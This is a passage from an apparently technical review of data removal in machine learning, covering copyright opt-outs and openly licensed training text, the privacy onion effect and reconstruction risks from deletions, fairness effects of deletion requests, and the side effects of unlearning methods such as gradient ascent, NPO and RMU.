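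Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, which took out another 4% of the tokens. The model's average score was 42.6%. It did no worse even on questions about politics and recent changes to Wikipedia, where the researchers had expected newspapers to help.

They attribute this to republished articles and other sources that report the same facts. Filtering only reduced the share of documents that had a run of 50 words or tokens in common with a New York Times article from 0.354% to 0.267%, because blogs and other sites had copied or quoted the newspaper. This is another case of masking, since removing one publisher changes little while copies remain elsewhere. An opt-out therefore removes less of an owner's work than the owner may expect.

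The filtered model did noticeably worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims written to mislead it. It also did worse in medicine. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered text and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without blocked medical sites such as WebMD and Healthline. Including those sites raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers, from 61.4% to 63.0%, and the score on a second test, on public health and science, from 44.5% to 46.9%. Restoring news sites, or mathematics and science sites, made no consistent difference to scores in those subjects.

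The medical result doesn't prove that medicine depends more on copyrighted text than other fields do, because the researchers restored far more text from blocked medical sites (about 10 billion tokens) than from blocked news sites (1 billion) or mathematics and science sites (1.4 billion). In the shorter run of 100 billion tokens, restoring the same medical sites slightly lowered the PubMedQA score.

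The study probably understates the total effect of opt-outs. FineWeb-Edu comes from Common Crawl, whose crawler skips sites that block it, so the "unfiltered" data was already missing some sites that had opted out.

In Norway, the restricted works made up a third of the larger collection and included most of the country's books and newspapers. The English-language opt-outs covered 8% of a collection in which thousands of other sites discuss the same subjects. That is a likely reason the two results differ, although the tests and models were also different.

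### Training only on openly licensed text

A stricter developer can train only on works in the public domain and works whose owners have given permission. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered 8 terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, patents, court decisions, parliamentary debates and old books. They accepted only licences that let anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose.

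The Common Pile paper compares identical models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 28 billion tokens from a different collection. The model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile did better than those trained on three earlier openly licensed collections on every test. It also did better than the model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, on school science and on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. But it did significantly worse than the FineWeb model on HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonsenseQA, which test everyday knowledge such as what someone is likely to do next or how to do a household task.

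Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the Common Pile lacks relevant text. Earlier research found that HellaSwag scores depend most on topics such as personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, which are scarce in the collection. Much of this scarcity is probably due to the requirement for an open licence. Someone who writes a blog about fishing rarely adds one, but also rarely blocks crawlers, so an opt-out rule would keep the blog. That is why the share of personal blogs rose slightly in Fan and colleagues' filtered data, while the Common Pile has few of them.

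Kandpal and colleagues then trained two larger models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters. The one trained on a trillion tokens beat older models of the same size and training budget, such as the first Llama, on more than half the tests, and by a wide margin on code. It again lagged on HellaSwag and PIQA. This comparison is less fair than the one with FineWeb. It makes open licensing look somewhat better than it is, because the older models date from 2023 and developers have since become better at preparing data.

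One training run of 2 trillion tokens on openly licensed text had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than the resulting model on most tests. A developer who wants to train on that much text would run short of openly licensed text long before web pages. The shortage is worse in languages other than English. *The German Commons* (2025) contains 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, so a run of a trillion tokens would have to go through it more than six times.

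The Common Pile ranked lower in later comparisons. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) trained matching models on many collections and found that the Comma data scored below every curated collection with mixed or unspecified licences, at every size tested. MixtureVitae, a newer permissively licensed collection with more instruction-like text, almost matched FineWeb-Edu on average when models with 1.7 billion parameters were trained on 300 billion tokens. But it scored higher only on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, and on the other nine tests it averaged 0.59, against 0.64 for FineWeb-Edu.

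These results show that a collection's quality depends on more than its licence. They also show that an average score can hide the same weakness, because a developer can make up the points on other tasks while the model stays worse at ordinary ones. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes TinyComma, a smaller model trained on the Common Pile. It was the best openly licensed model of its size but still trailed models trained on unlicensed text.

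### Long texts without Books3

Books are among the few sources of long, continuous text. Books3, a large collection of copyrighted books, was part of the public training set RedPajama until infringement claims led to its removal. In *Stacked from One*, Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared methods for extending how much text a model can handle, with and without Books3 in the additional training data.

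With a method called YaRN, removing Books3 raised perplexity on old public-domain books by 13%, from 6.32 to 7.14, for passages of 32,000 tokens. With another method, CEPE, it rose by only 2%, from 6.66 to 6.80. Han and colleagues suggest that books by expert writers are better structured and less noisy than other text.

The loss also extended to shorter passages and to text other than books. With YaRN, perplexity rose by 11% on passages of 4,000 tokens and by 10% on scientific papers of 32,000 tokens. Han and colleagues reran CEPE from its published code to get the figures without Books3, so small differences in training may account for some of that 2%.

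### An early estimate by unlearning

In *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024), Zhao, Du and colleagues tried to measure the value of 48 kinds of training data without retraining a model for each. They made Llama-2-7B unlearn one kind at a time and tested what else got worse. Unlearning books hurt 16 abilities more than unlearning the average dataset did, which put books among the most valuable data.

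The method alternated between raising the model's error on the target texts and training it normally on other texts. It stopped when the model predicted the target texts as badly as the original model predicted scrambled versions of them. But a model that had never trained on mathematics articles would still have learned English grammar and common phrases, so it would predict such an article far better than a jumble of its words. The stopping rule therefore makes the model predict the target texts much worse than the retrained reference does.

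In one test, Zhao and colleagues had the model unlearn Wikipedia's mathematics articles. Perplexity rose from 5.60 to 28.14 on mathematics and from 5.48 to 10.64 on physics. Some of the rise in physics may reflect knowledge that physics shares with mathematics, and some is probably damage from the unlearning. Nobody can separate these effects without a model retrained without the removed data, either in this test or in the value the method assigned to books.

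### Stopping copies or removing influence

Many copyright owners object mainly to a model reproducing their work, while others don't want the model to have benefited from it at all. Removing all of a work's influence means making the model match one retrained without it. Preventing reproduction is a narrower aim, and it should preserve the model's knowledge of facts in the work, because US copyright law doesn't protect facts.

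In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Boyi Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested the narrower aim. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on CNN articles until it had memorised some of them, then tried eight ways to stop it from repeating a blocked set. The table shows six of these methods. The second column gives the chance that a method's output resembled the blocked article less than the output of another, randomly chosen method did. The fact scores, from 0 to 100, measure how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones.

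| Method | Success against copying | Facts in blocked articles | Facts in other articles | MMLU | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 40.5 | 40.6 | 35.3% | 1.00 |
| Instruction not to copy | 54.1% | 33.4 | 33.0 | 34.0% | 1.00 |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 37.9 | 35.3% | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5 | 40.6 | 35.3% | 0.53 |
| Unlearning by gradient ascent | 30.3% | 26.9 | 25.8 | 27.9% | 1.00 |
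| Unlearning by gradient difference | 64.1% | 16.9 | 16.2 | 15.8% | 1.00 |
| Unlearning by preference optimisation | 66.2% | 28.3 | 24.7 | 33.1% | 1.00 |

MemFree blocks any word that would complete a sequence found in a blocked article. Its side effects are small, but the model often still reproduced the text with a misspelling or an extra space. R-CAD looks up the blocked article and steers the model away from words the article makes more likely. It halves the model's speed, and its perfect fact scores are misleading because it was usually inactive during those questions. When it retrieved the right article every time, the score for blocked facts fell to 5.7.

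The two unlearning methods that worked best against copying cut the model's score by 39% and 60% on articles that nobody had asked to block. Preference optimisation preserved most of the model's MMLU score but lowered its conversation rating from 4.7 to 2.4 out of 10.

Losing the articles can explain little of this drop. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 48.2% on MMLU before it was fine-tuned on the articles and 35.3% afterwards. The original model approximates one retrained without the articles, so removing their influence should have raised the score. All the unlearning methods lowered it instead, because they also changed parameters that the model needed for other tasks.

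Gradient ascent also caused severe losses in newer tests. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), two variants of it left models with almost no knowledge of the news articles and books they were supposed to keep. The paper's own method preserved much more of that knowledge and made models forget the target works more thoroughly than existing methods did, so losses on that scale aren't inevitable.

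Beyond a story's exact words, EU law may also protect its characters, plot and invented world. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) used an unlearning method called NPO, which cut exact copying of the target works from nearly every test to none in both languages studied. The paper points out that counting exact copies can't show whether a new story is still too close to the original in its characters, plot or world. By the paper's broader measures, NPO also greatly reduced similarity in style and content. A developer who has to prevent such similarities must suppress more than specific sentences, so the model can keep less of what it learned from the work.

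Filtering before training avoids damage from the removal method, but it doesn't fully achieve either aim while copies remain on other sites. Fan and colleagues' filtered model reproduced slightly shorter passages of New York Times articles than the unfiltered one. It answered 27.5% of questions about the articles correctly, compared with 28.9% for the unfiltered model, which they interpret as lost knowledge. That gap could easily be chance, since there were 1,000 questions and guessing would be expected to score 25%. In the longer training run, restoring news sites near the end didn't improve the score.

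Deleting training data also cannot stop a chatbot from copying an article it has just looked up online. Wei and colleagues tested this by putting blocked news articles in the prompt. An instruction not to copy raised the success rate from 25.4% to 59.1% for Llama-2-7B-chat and left the fact scores intact. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rate rose only from 15.9% to 28.4%.

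## What happens to everyone else when personal data are removed?

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have organisations erase their personal data, and the California Consumer Privacy Act includes a similar right. Deleting some people's data from a model can weaken the privacy of others who made no request, even if the developer removes the data completely by retraining from scratch. It can also change who gets wrong answers from the model, because some groups may request deletion more often than others.

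### The privacy onion effect

Researchers often measure exposure with a *membership inference attack*, an attempt to work out whether a model was trained on a particular example. This works because models usually behave a little differently on examples they were trained on, especially unusual ones they have memorised. Membership can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person has HIV.

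In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained 200,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. With that many models, they could precisely rank every image by how often an attack correctly identified whether a model had been trained on it. They then deleted the 5,000 most exposed images and repeated the experiment with the other 45,000.

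The table gives the share of training images that the attack identified at a threshold where it wrongly identified only one in 10,000 of the images a model hadn't trained on.

| Images attacked | Images available for training | Share identified |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | All 50,000 | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 less exposed | All 50,000 | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000 | Only those 45,000 | 0.6% |

The deletion cut the attack's success rate from 1.5% to 0.6%. Without side effects, the rate would have fallen to 0.1%. The improvement came from removing the most exposed images, because the 45,000 that remained became six times as easy to identify as before.

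Carlini and colleagues call this the *privacy onion effect*, because removing one layer of exposed examples uncovers another. They also found it on CIFAR-100.

### Why a new layer appears

Noise in the ranking, which could have led the researchers to delete the wrong images, didn't cause the result. When they split their models into two sets of 100,000 and ranked the images separately with each, 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images were the same. The smaller dataset wasn't responsible either, since deleting 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 least exposed, left the attack about as successful as before.

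Carlini and colleagues tested whether the effect occurs because a network has limited room for memorising, so that deleting some memorised images makes room for others. They replaced the deleted images with 5,000 randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100, which again gave the network many odd examples to memorise. This didn't restore the protection that the deleted images had given. Duplicates couldn't explain the effect either, because it persisted after the researchers removed 5,275 near-identical images from the dataset.

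Their remaining explanation is that an image looks ordinary to the model only as long as the data include other images like it. Least squares has an exact version of this. Deleting example i changes the leverage of a remaining example j from h_j to

h_j + h_ij² / (1 − h_i),

where h_ij is the entry of the hat matrix that links the two. The added term is never negative, so a deletion can only raise the leverage of the examples that stay. For the two copies of the large fruit receipt, deleting one raised the other's leverage from 0.43 to 0.75. If two examples have little in common, h_ij is close to zero and almost nothing changes.

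Neural networks don't follow this formula exactly, but Carlini and colleagues found a similar local pattern. They measured exposure as the attack's *advantage*, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. They picked the ten images whose exposure rose most after all 5,000 images were deleted, leaving out any with duplicates. The average advantage on these ten had risen from 0.42 to 0.80. Deleting 25 well-chosen images for each of them produced more than half of that rise. For ten random images, deleting the 25 most influential raised the advantage by only 0.08.

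Even images that had seemed safe could become exposed. For ten images on which the attack had barely beaten guessing, deleting 25 others raised its average advantage from 0.02 to 0.14. A developer's assurance that someone's data are safe can therefore become false after a few other people have their data deleted. The experiment's choice of what to delete is fairly realistic, because people who learn that they are highly exposed are probably among the most likely to request deletion. A malicious person could also request deletions to expose someone else.

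### Email addresses in a language model

A language model can reveal that someone's data were in its training set, and it can also repeat the data. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted real email addresses, each appearing only once. The addresses came from a public archive of messages from the energy company Enron.

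The researchers gave the model 25,000 prompts and recorded which of these addresses it produced. Then they deleted those addresses from the data and fine-tuned the original model again. The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that the first model hadn't. They deleted these too and repeated the process. The fourth retrained model produced no new addresses, though it might have with different prompts.

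To allow for chance differences between training runs, Borkar and colleagues trained five more models on the full data as controls. In all five comparisons, the models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than the controls. The newly revealed addresses had also been almost as easy for the first model to predict as those it had produced, so they were apparently close to being memorised from the start.

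Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones, whereas deleting a random tenth of CIFAR-10 barely changed the attack's success. The two results may be compatible, because Carlini and colleagues averaged the attack's success over all images, while Borkar and colleagues looked for individual addresses that hadn't appeared before.

Training on more personal data can also increase exposure. When Borkar and colleagues doubled the number of addresses in the training data, the number that appeared in the model's output rose from 57 to 283 with one common way of generating text. Addresses that were already in the data also became easier to extract, in one case by a factor of more than seven. So a large deletion may well reduce the total number of people exposed while exposing a few who were previously safe.

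Some deletions even protect other people. In a further experiment, 177 addresses became extractable only after the model had trained on later text. Borkar and colleagues removed the parts of that text that contained matching names and repeated that stage of training. Only 10 of the 177 addresses could then be extracted.

### When perfect retraining reveals the rest

Suppose a website publishes the total of its members' savings, which is 100 euros. Alice has her record deleted, and the total falls to 70. Anyone who saw both numbers knows that Alice had 30 euros. Her request revealed her savings, but at least she chose to make it.

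If a site publishes the median, or middle value, of its members' savings, deleting one member's data can expose another's. If five members have 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros, the site publishes 40. When the member with 60 leaves, the site publishes the lower of the two middle values, 30, which is the exact savings of a member who didn't request a deletion.

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, use the median as an illustration but concede that it exposes somebody's value even before any deletion. They therefore prove a stronger result, using a task that an algorithm can carry out once with differential privacy, revealing very little about anyone. If the algorithm must act after each deletion as though it had been retrained without the deleted records, someone who controls very few records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset.

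In a simplified version, a clinic holds the ages of Ana (30), Ben (40) and Cleo (50), and three blank records that belong to an outsider. The clinic must publish the sum of two ages, and the number of blank records determines which two.

| Blank records left | Sum the clinic must publish | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ana and Ben | 70 |
| 2 | Ben and Cleo | 90 |
| 1 | Ana and Cleo | 80 |

No single sum reveals anyone's age, but the outsider can see all three sums by having two blank records deleted, one after the other. The sums total 240 and count each person twice, so the three ages add up to 120. Ana must be 120 − 90 = 30, Ben 120 − 80 = 40, and Cleo 120 − 70 = 50. The clinic can't avoid this while imitating perfect retraining, because each new sum is what it would have published if the deleted records had never existed.

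In the actual proof the answers are noisy, but the outsider gets enough of them to recover nearly everything. The task is artificial. The outsider also has to see a new result after each deletion, so a developer who handles a year's requests in one batch reveals less. Cohen and colleagues also simulated a more ordinary case, in which a standard algorithm sorts numbers into two clusters and runs again after every deletion. An attacker could work out several of the remaining numbers exactly from the published cluster centres.

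### A guarantee for the people who stay

Differential privacy for the whole series of results would prevent such attacks, but it can make the results much less accurate. Cohen and colleagues propose a weaker guarantee, which they call *undeleted-safe*. It requires that someone who knows the first result and the deleted records could have produced all the later results without further access to the data. That person therefore can't learn anything new from the later results about the people whose data were kept.

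The sum of savings passes this test, because anyone who knows the original sum and Alice's 30 euros can calculate the new sum, 100 − 30 = 70. The median fails, because someone who knows the original median, 40, and the deleted value, 60, can't work out the new median, 30.

The guarantee doesn't protect Alice, and it doesn't restrict what the first result reveals. A developer can limit what that result reveals by adding noise to the first sum and then subtracting each deleted value exactly. With this method, the error doesn't grow with the number of deletions, but it would have to if the developer also wanted to protect the people whose data are deleted.

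An algorithm that ignores every deletion request is also undeleted-safe, because its results never change. The guarantee is therefore useful only alongside a separate requirement to delete. Cohen and colleagues show how to meet the guarantee for sums, approximate medians and methods that depend on a few totals. They don't show how to meet it for neural networks, and the onion effect suggests that ordinary retraining would fail, since the retrained model reveals information about the remaining images that the original model did not.

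### Who asks for deletion?

Researchers usually test unlearning by deleting random examples, but real requests are unlikely to be random. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* cites earlier work suggesting that wealthy and highly educated people are more likely to have their data removed. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, add that people may coordinate their requests, as members of an authors' guild might, or wait to see how the model changes after other people's data are removed.

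The first analysis uses a simple model that memorises one label for each kind of example, so its accuracy falls only when a kind disappears completely. The two kinds are equally common, and the requesters can delete about half the data. If they know which kind happens to have fewer examples, they can raise the expected error rate to 3/16. If each acts without knowing what the others hold, they can raise it to at most 1/8, so coordination makes the damage 50% greater.

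Cianfarani and Cohen also trained classifiers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and retrained them as they deleted 9,000 in batches.

| How they chose the images | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| At random | 83.2% |
| Most valuable first, ranked once | 81.6% |
| Most valuable first, ranked again after each batch | 62.7% |

An image's value here is its estimated contribution to the model's accuracy. The last row is close to a worst case, because the requesters would have to know the whole dataset and be trying to do as much damage as possible. Deleting the images most exposed to a membership attack reduced accuracy only slightly more than deleting images at random. These are average accuracies, so they don't show whether some classes lost more accuracy than others.

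### An example with two groups

Deletion requests that come mostly from one group can reverse a model's decisions even if nobody intends harm. Suppose a bank has records of 100 past borrowers with irregular incomes, 60 musicians and 40 fishermen. The bank's model can't distinguish the two groups, so it makes the same decision for all applicants with irregular incomes. It approves them if most of the borrowers on record repaid.

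Thirty musicians then have their records deleted. They are typical of the group, so the share who repaid stays the same among those who remain.

| | All records | After 30 musicians leave |
|---|---|---|
| Musicians who repaid / defaulted | 48 / 12 | 24 / 6 |
| Fishermen who repaid / defaulted | 10 / 30 | 10 / 30 |
| Total who repaid / defaulted | 58 / 42 | 34 / 36 |
| Decision | Lend | Refuse |
| Wrong decisions about musicians | 20% | 80% |
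| Wrong decisions about fishermen | 75% | 25% |

The error rates assume that future applicants repay as often as those in the full records. The bank now turns away musicians who would have repaid, including some who never asked it to delete anything. If 30 borrowers had left the records at random, the remaining 70 would have included about 41 who repaid and 29 who defaulted, and the bank would still lend.

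This is a case of shifted proportions, since the remaining musicians still show how reliable musicians are. Counting each remaining musician twice, following the reweighting that De Min and colleagues propose, restores the totals to 58 and 42.

Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2023) warn in *Fair Machine Unlearning* that if deletions make a model worse for a group, more of its members may ask to have their data deleted, and the model may then get even worse for that group.

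### How much do error rates shift in practice?

The effect on real data has often been smaller than in this example. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* tested small neural networks that predicted income, criminal reoffending and whether a bank's customers would open a deposit account. Deleting half of one group's data and retraining changed the fairness measures only slightly, and deleting up to 20% at random had no clear effect. The earlier example was extreme because the bank's two groups behaved in opposite ways and the vote was fairly close. If both groups follow similar patterns, the remaining data can largely make up for what was deleted.

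Oesterling and colleagues simulated requests from racial minorities and majorities in data on reoffending, income and school students. They measured fairness by the *equalised odds* gap, which is

½ (|TPR_a − TPR_b| + |FPR_a − FPR_b|),

where a and b are the two groups. For loans, TPR is the share of people who would repay and get a loan, and FPR is the share of people who would default and get one anyway. In the income data, deleting minority records actually narrowed the gap for models trained in the ordinary way. The researchers suggest that removing outliers can sometimes make a model fairer.

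But a small gap doesn't mean both groups get equally accurate decisions. The bank treats all applicants alike, so its gap is zero before and after the deletion, even though the error rate for musicians rises from 20% to 80%. Anyone studying deletions should therefore report each group's error rate as well as the gap.

### Unlearning with a fairness penalty

A developer can reduce the gap by adding a penalty to the training loss. Oesterling and colleagues use a penalty that grows when the model gives different average scores to members of the two groups who had the same outcome. An ordinary loss has a separate term for each person, so deleting someone removes one term. The penalty makes unlearning harder because it compares each person with everyone in the other group who had the same outcome, so deleting one person changes many comparisons.

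Their method calculates how these comparisons change and then updates the model with a Newton step. In tests on logistic regression, it closely matched retraining with the same penalty and was 2 to 20 times faster. It also kept the gap smaller than methods without a penalty did, whether the deletion requests came from the minority, the majority or people chosen at random.

The penalty worked less well when few members of a group were left in the data. The minority made up only 10% of the income data, so the largest deletion removed nearly all of the minority's records. Results then varied widely from run to run, even with full retraining, because the penalty had almost no minority records to compare with the majority's.

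## What damage does unlearning do that retraining would not?

Retraining without the flagged data changes a model only in ways that result from the data's absence. Unlearning instead starts from the trained model and changes its parameters until it handles the forget set differently. The model uses the same parameters for other inputs, so its predictions on those inputs change too. Inputs that resemble the forget set are usually most at risk.

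### Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point

*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training for the forget set, so each step raises the loss on the deleted examples.

The apple price fitted to the original six fruit receipts is 1.75 euros, and retraining without the receipt for three apples lowers it to 1.00. Suppose a developer instead uses gradient ascent on that receipt, with squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01. Each step makes the error on the receipt 18% larger. After eight steps the apple price is 1.06 euros, close to the retrained price, but after twenty it is −4.85 euros. The developer can't tell when to stop without knowing the retrained price.

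The pear price doesn't move, because the deleted receipt lists no pears. Dolgova and Stich proved a general version of this for linear regression. When gradient ascent removes one example with features x, the average extra squared error on a retained example q, compared with retraining, is approximately

(q'x)² · c · σ².

Here q'x is the overlap between the two examples (the sum of the products of their matching features), and σ² is the variance of the noise in the recorded values. The factor c depends on the deleted example and on the number and size of the steps, but not on q. Doubling the overlap therefore quadruples the damage. The proof assumes a large dataset with normally distributed features, where retraining without one example would change almost nothing, so nearly all of the extra error comes from the unlearning method.

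Language models have a similar problem. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent alone briefly brings a model closer to the retrained reference, but then the model's performance on other tasks quickly drops to zero and it starts to write gibberish. They attribute this to the size of the update steps, which barely shrink even when the model already gives a forget example a probability near zero.

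Their alternative, *negative preference optimisation* (NPO), reduces the push as the model forgets. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to a forget text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average of

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive constant. For each text, this amounts to gradient ascent with the step multiplied by

2r^β / (1 + r^β).

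At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is also 1. With β = 1, the multiplier is about 0.02 once the text is 100 times less likely than it was at the start. If β is close to zero, the multiplier stays near 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a set of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Earlier methods struggled to make a model forget 10% of this data, while versions of NPO gave reasonable results for 50% or more. For any one text, though, NPO pushes the model in the same direction as gradient ascent, so similar texts also become less likely, even if the damage stops sooner.

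### Random labels and the limits of repair

A classifier can also unlearn by training on the deleted examples with random labels. If those examples include couches, the model might learn to call one a lamp and another a shark.

Dolgova and Stich analysed this damage for logistic regression with at least as many features as examples. Such a model can fit every training example, so in their setting retraining leaves the scores of the retained examples (the numbers the model converts into probabilities) unchanged. Any change that unlearning makes to those scores is therefore damage.

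The damage to an example depends on its *projection* onto the span of the deleted examples, which is the part of its features that a weighted sum of the deleted examples can reproduce. The remainder is orthogonal to every deleted example. Apart from a general shrinkage of all scores, the random labels change the example's score only through the projection. If the deleted example has features (3, 0) and a retained one has (1, 1), the projection is (1, 0), a third of the deleted example, so the retained example's score changes by a third as much as the deleted one's.

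A model trained on random labels for long enough, with a penalty on large parameters, ends up giving every input a probability of 50%. Developers therefore usually stop early and also train on the retained data with its true labels.

Further training repairs the model's behaviour on the retained examples, but not necessarily on new inputs that resemble the deleted ones. For example, suppose a new input lies halfway between a retained example and a deleted one. A model retrained without the deleted data scores the retained example 4 and the deleted one 2, so the new input scores 3, a probability of 95%. Unlearning with random labels pulls the deleted example's score to 0, while further training holds the retained one at 4. The new input now scores 2, or 88%, but a developer who checks only the retained training data would not see this drop.

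### Couches that nobody asked to delete

Dolgova and Stich also looked for local damage in neural networks by making a classifier of MNIST's handwritten digits unlearn all the 9s. The digits closest to 9 in the network's internal representation lost the most accuracy compared with retraining, both with gradient ascent and with random labels.

The table gives fuller results for the couch experiment, in which the researchers deleted half of the couch pictures from CIFAR-100. It shows the percentage of pictures each model classified correctly, averaged over five runs. The local teacher is the researchers' own method.

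| Method | Retained couches | Deleted couches | New couches | All test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 | 72.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 | 69.6 |
| Random labels | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 | 67.9 |
| Influence unlearning | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 | 71.5 |
| Local teacher | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 | 70.8 |

After gradient ascent, the network did about equally badly on the couches it was supposed to forget and the ones it was supposed to keep, so it had become worse at couches in general. Its accuracy on the deleted couches was still 21 points above the retrained network's, and matching it would have taken more gradient ascent and done even more damage to the others.

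Random labels gave a different pattern from the one in the theory. Accuracy fell on the retained couch examples, while average accuracy on new ones was almost the same as after retraining. The theory describes a much simpler model trained to completion, and this network was trained for only 20 passes over the data.

### A teacher trained on the neighbours

The ideal label for a deleted picture of a couch is whatever the retrained reference would predict for it, but a developer who had that model wouldn't need to unlearn anything. Dolgova and Stich instead approximate its predictions with a small network, the *local teacher*. They average the original network's representations of the deleted pictures, find the 1,000 retained pictures closest to that average, and train the teacher on those with their true labels. The original network then trains on the retained pictures with their true labels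 and on the deleted ones with the teacher's predictions.

The teacher classified 47.9% of the deleted couches correctly, almost the same as the reference, but this works only if the teacher trains on similar pictures. A teacher trained on 1,000 random pictures, very few of which would have been couches, classified only 0.3% correctly. The network that learned from that teacher classified 20.0% of the deleted couches correctly, far worse than the reference, and 37.6% of new couches, also worse than the reference.

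Using the labels of nearby pictures directly, without the teacher, also failed, leaving accuracy on the deleted couches at 67.1% even with 1,000 neighbours. The full method took 227 seconds, about a seventh as long as retraining.

The teacher's remaining shortfall of 6.6 points on new couches could be due to chance. The method did less well when 90% of the couches were deleted. The reference classified 98.8% of the retained couches and 17.8% of new ones correctly, compared with 75.6% and 9.4% for the local teacher. The local teacher still did much better than influence unlearning, which classified only 17.6% of the retained couches correctly. But a class that has lost most of its data has few neighbours left to train a teacher on, so the method is weakest for the groups with the least data.

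### When similar pictures suffer less than average

Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, tried to protect similar pictures by choosing more carefully which parameters to change. The existing method they modified finds the parameters most important to the forget set, up to 30% of the total, resets them to random values and trains only those on the retained data. Their version subtracts each parameter's importance to the retained data from its importance to the forget set, so it leaves in place many parameters that are important to both.

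They deleted 5,000 random pictures from a training set of 40,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. To measure local damage, they found the retained picture most similar to each deleted one, which gave 4,575 different pictures. The table shows how many percentage points each method fell short of retraining.

| Method | Similar retained pictures | All retained pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance to the forget set only | 0.31 | 0.49 | 2.58 |
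| Importance to the retained data subtracted | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

The new version did better on all three measures, but the damage to similar pictures was already tiny. The improvement from 0.31 to 0.04 points amounts to a difference of about 12 pictures, and the results have no error bars. Similar pictures also suffered less than retained pictures in general, the opposite of what happened to the couches.

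Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the similar pictures were mostly typical ones, which a network easily relearns from the rest of the data. A random deletion also leaves thousands of examples of every class, whereas the couch experiment cut one class in half. Both methods trained on the similar pictures again after resetting the parameters, so the test could hardly detect damage that appears only on new inputs. The new pictures did lose more, but the experiment didn't separate out those that resembled the deleted ones.

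The original network classified 78.3% of new cats correctly and the unlearned one 68.9%, a loss of 9.4 points. The retrained network classified only 67.4% correctly, so the unlearning method did no measurable harm to cats beyond retraining. On birds, the method accounts for 1.8 of the 7.7 points lost. Some of the remaining loss may be due to shorter training, since the retrained network trained for 35 passes and the original for 50. The researchers nonetheless attribute the large losses on cats and birds to the unlearning method.

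### Making an image model forget young women

Suppressing one group of people in a model may change how the model labels other groups. Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* using CLIP, which labels a picture by finding the caption that fits it best. The pictures were photographs of celebrities' faces, and the captions described a young woman, a young man, an old woman or an old man.

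The simplest method was to delete the caption for young women. In one of the three versions of CLIP tested, accuracy on young women fell from 98.8% to zero, as intended. Accuracy on old women rose from about 26% to 97%, while accuracy on young and old men changed by less than one point. The other two versions showed the same pattern. CLIP represents young women as more similar to old women than to young men, so without the right caption it tends to label them as old women.

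However, the large change for old women is an improvement. The original model mislabelled about three quarters of them, evidently mostly as young women, and deleting the caption for young women removed that mistake. The damage was to young women, whom the model could no longer label correctly.

Another method did harm the groups it was meant to leave alone. It removed from every picture's representation the direction that separates the average young woman from the average of the other faces. Accuracy on young women fell only to 64.3%. It fell by 29.9 points for young men and 34.5 points for old men, and barely changed for old women. Deleting a caption moved errors between groups of the same gender, but this method did most of its damage to men.

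None of these methods removes the influence of any training pictures, and Haruna and colleagues had no retrained model for comparison. A model trained without photographs of young women might also label young women as old, and that error would come from the missing data. The study shows that suppressing one group can greatly change the errors on other groups, but it can't show how much of that change retraining would have avoided.

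### Scrambling what a language model represents

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works inside a language model instead of on its answers. It picks one of the model's layers and trains the model so that forget texts produce meaningless activations there, while other texts produce the same ones as before. In the form given by *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), training minimises

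‖a(forget text) − c·u‖² + w · ‖a(retain text) − a₀(retain text)‖².

Here a stands for the activations of the model being changed and a₀ for those of the original. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, c sets how far to push the activations, and w sets how strongly to protect the retain texts. Later layers get noise instead of a usable representation of the forget text, so the model can't answer questions about it. A harmless question about viruses may produce activations close to those of a hazardous one. Unless the retain texts include something similar, nothing prevents RMU from scrambling the harmless question's activations too.

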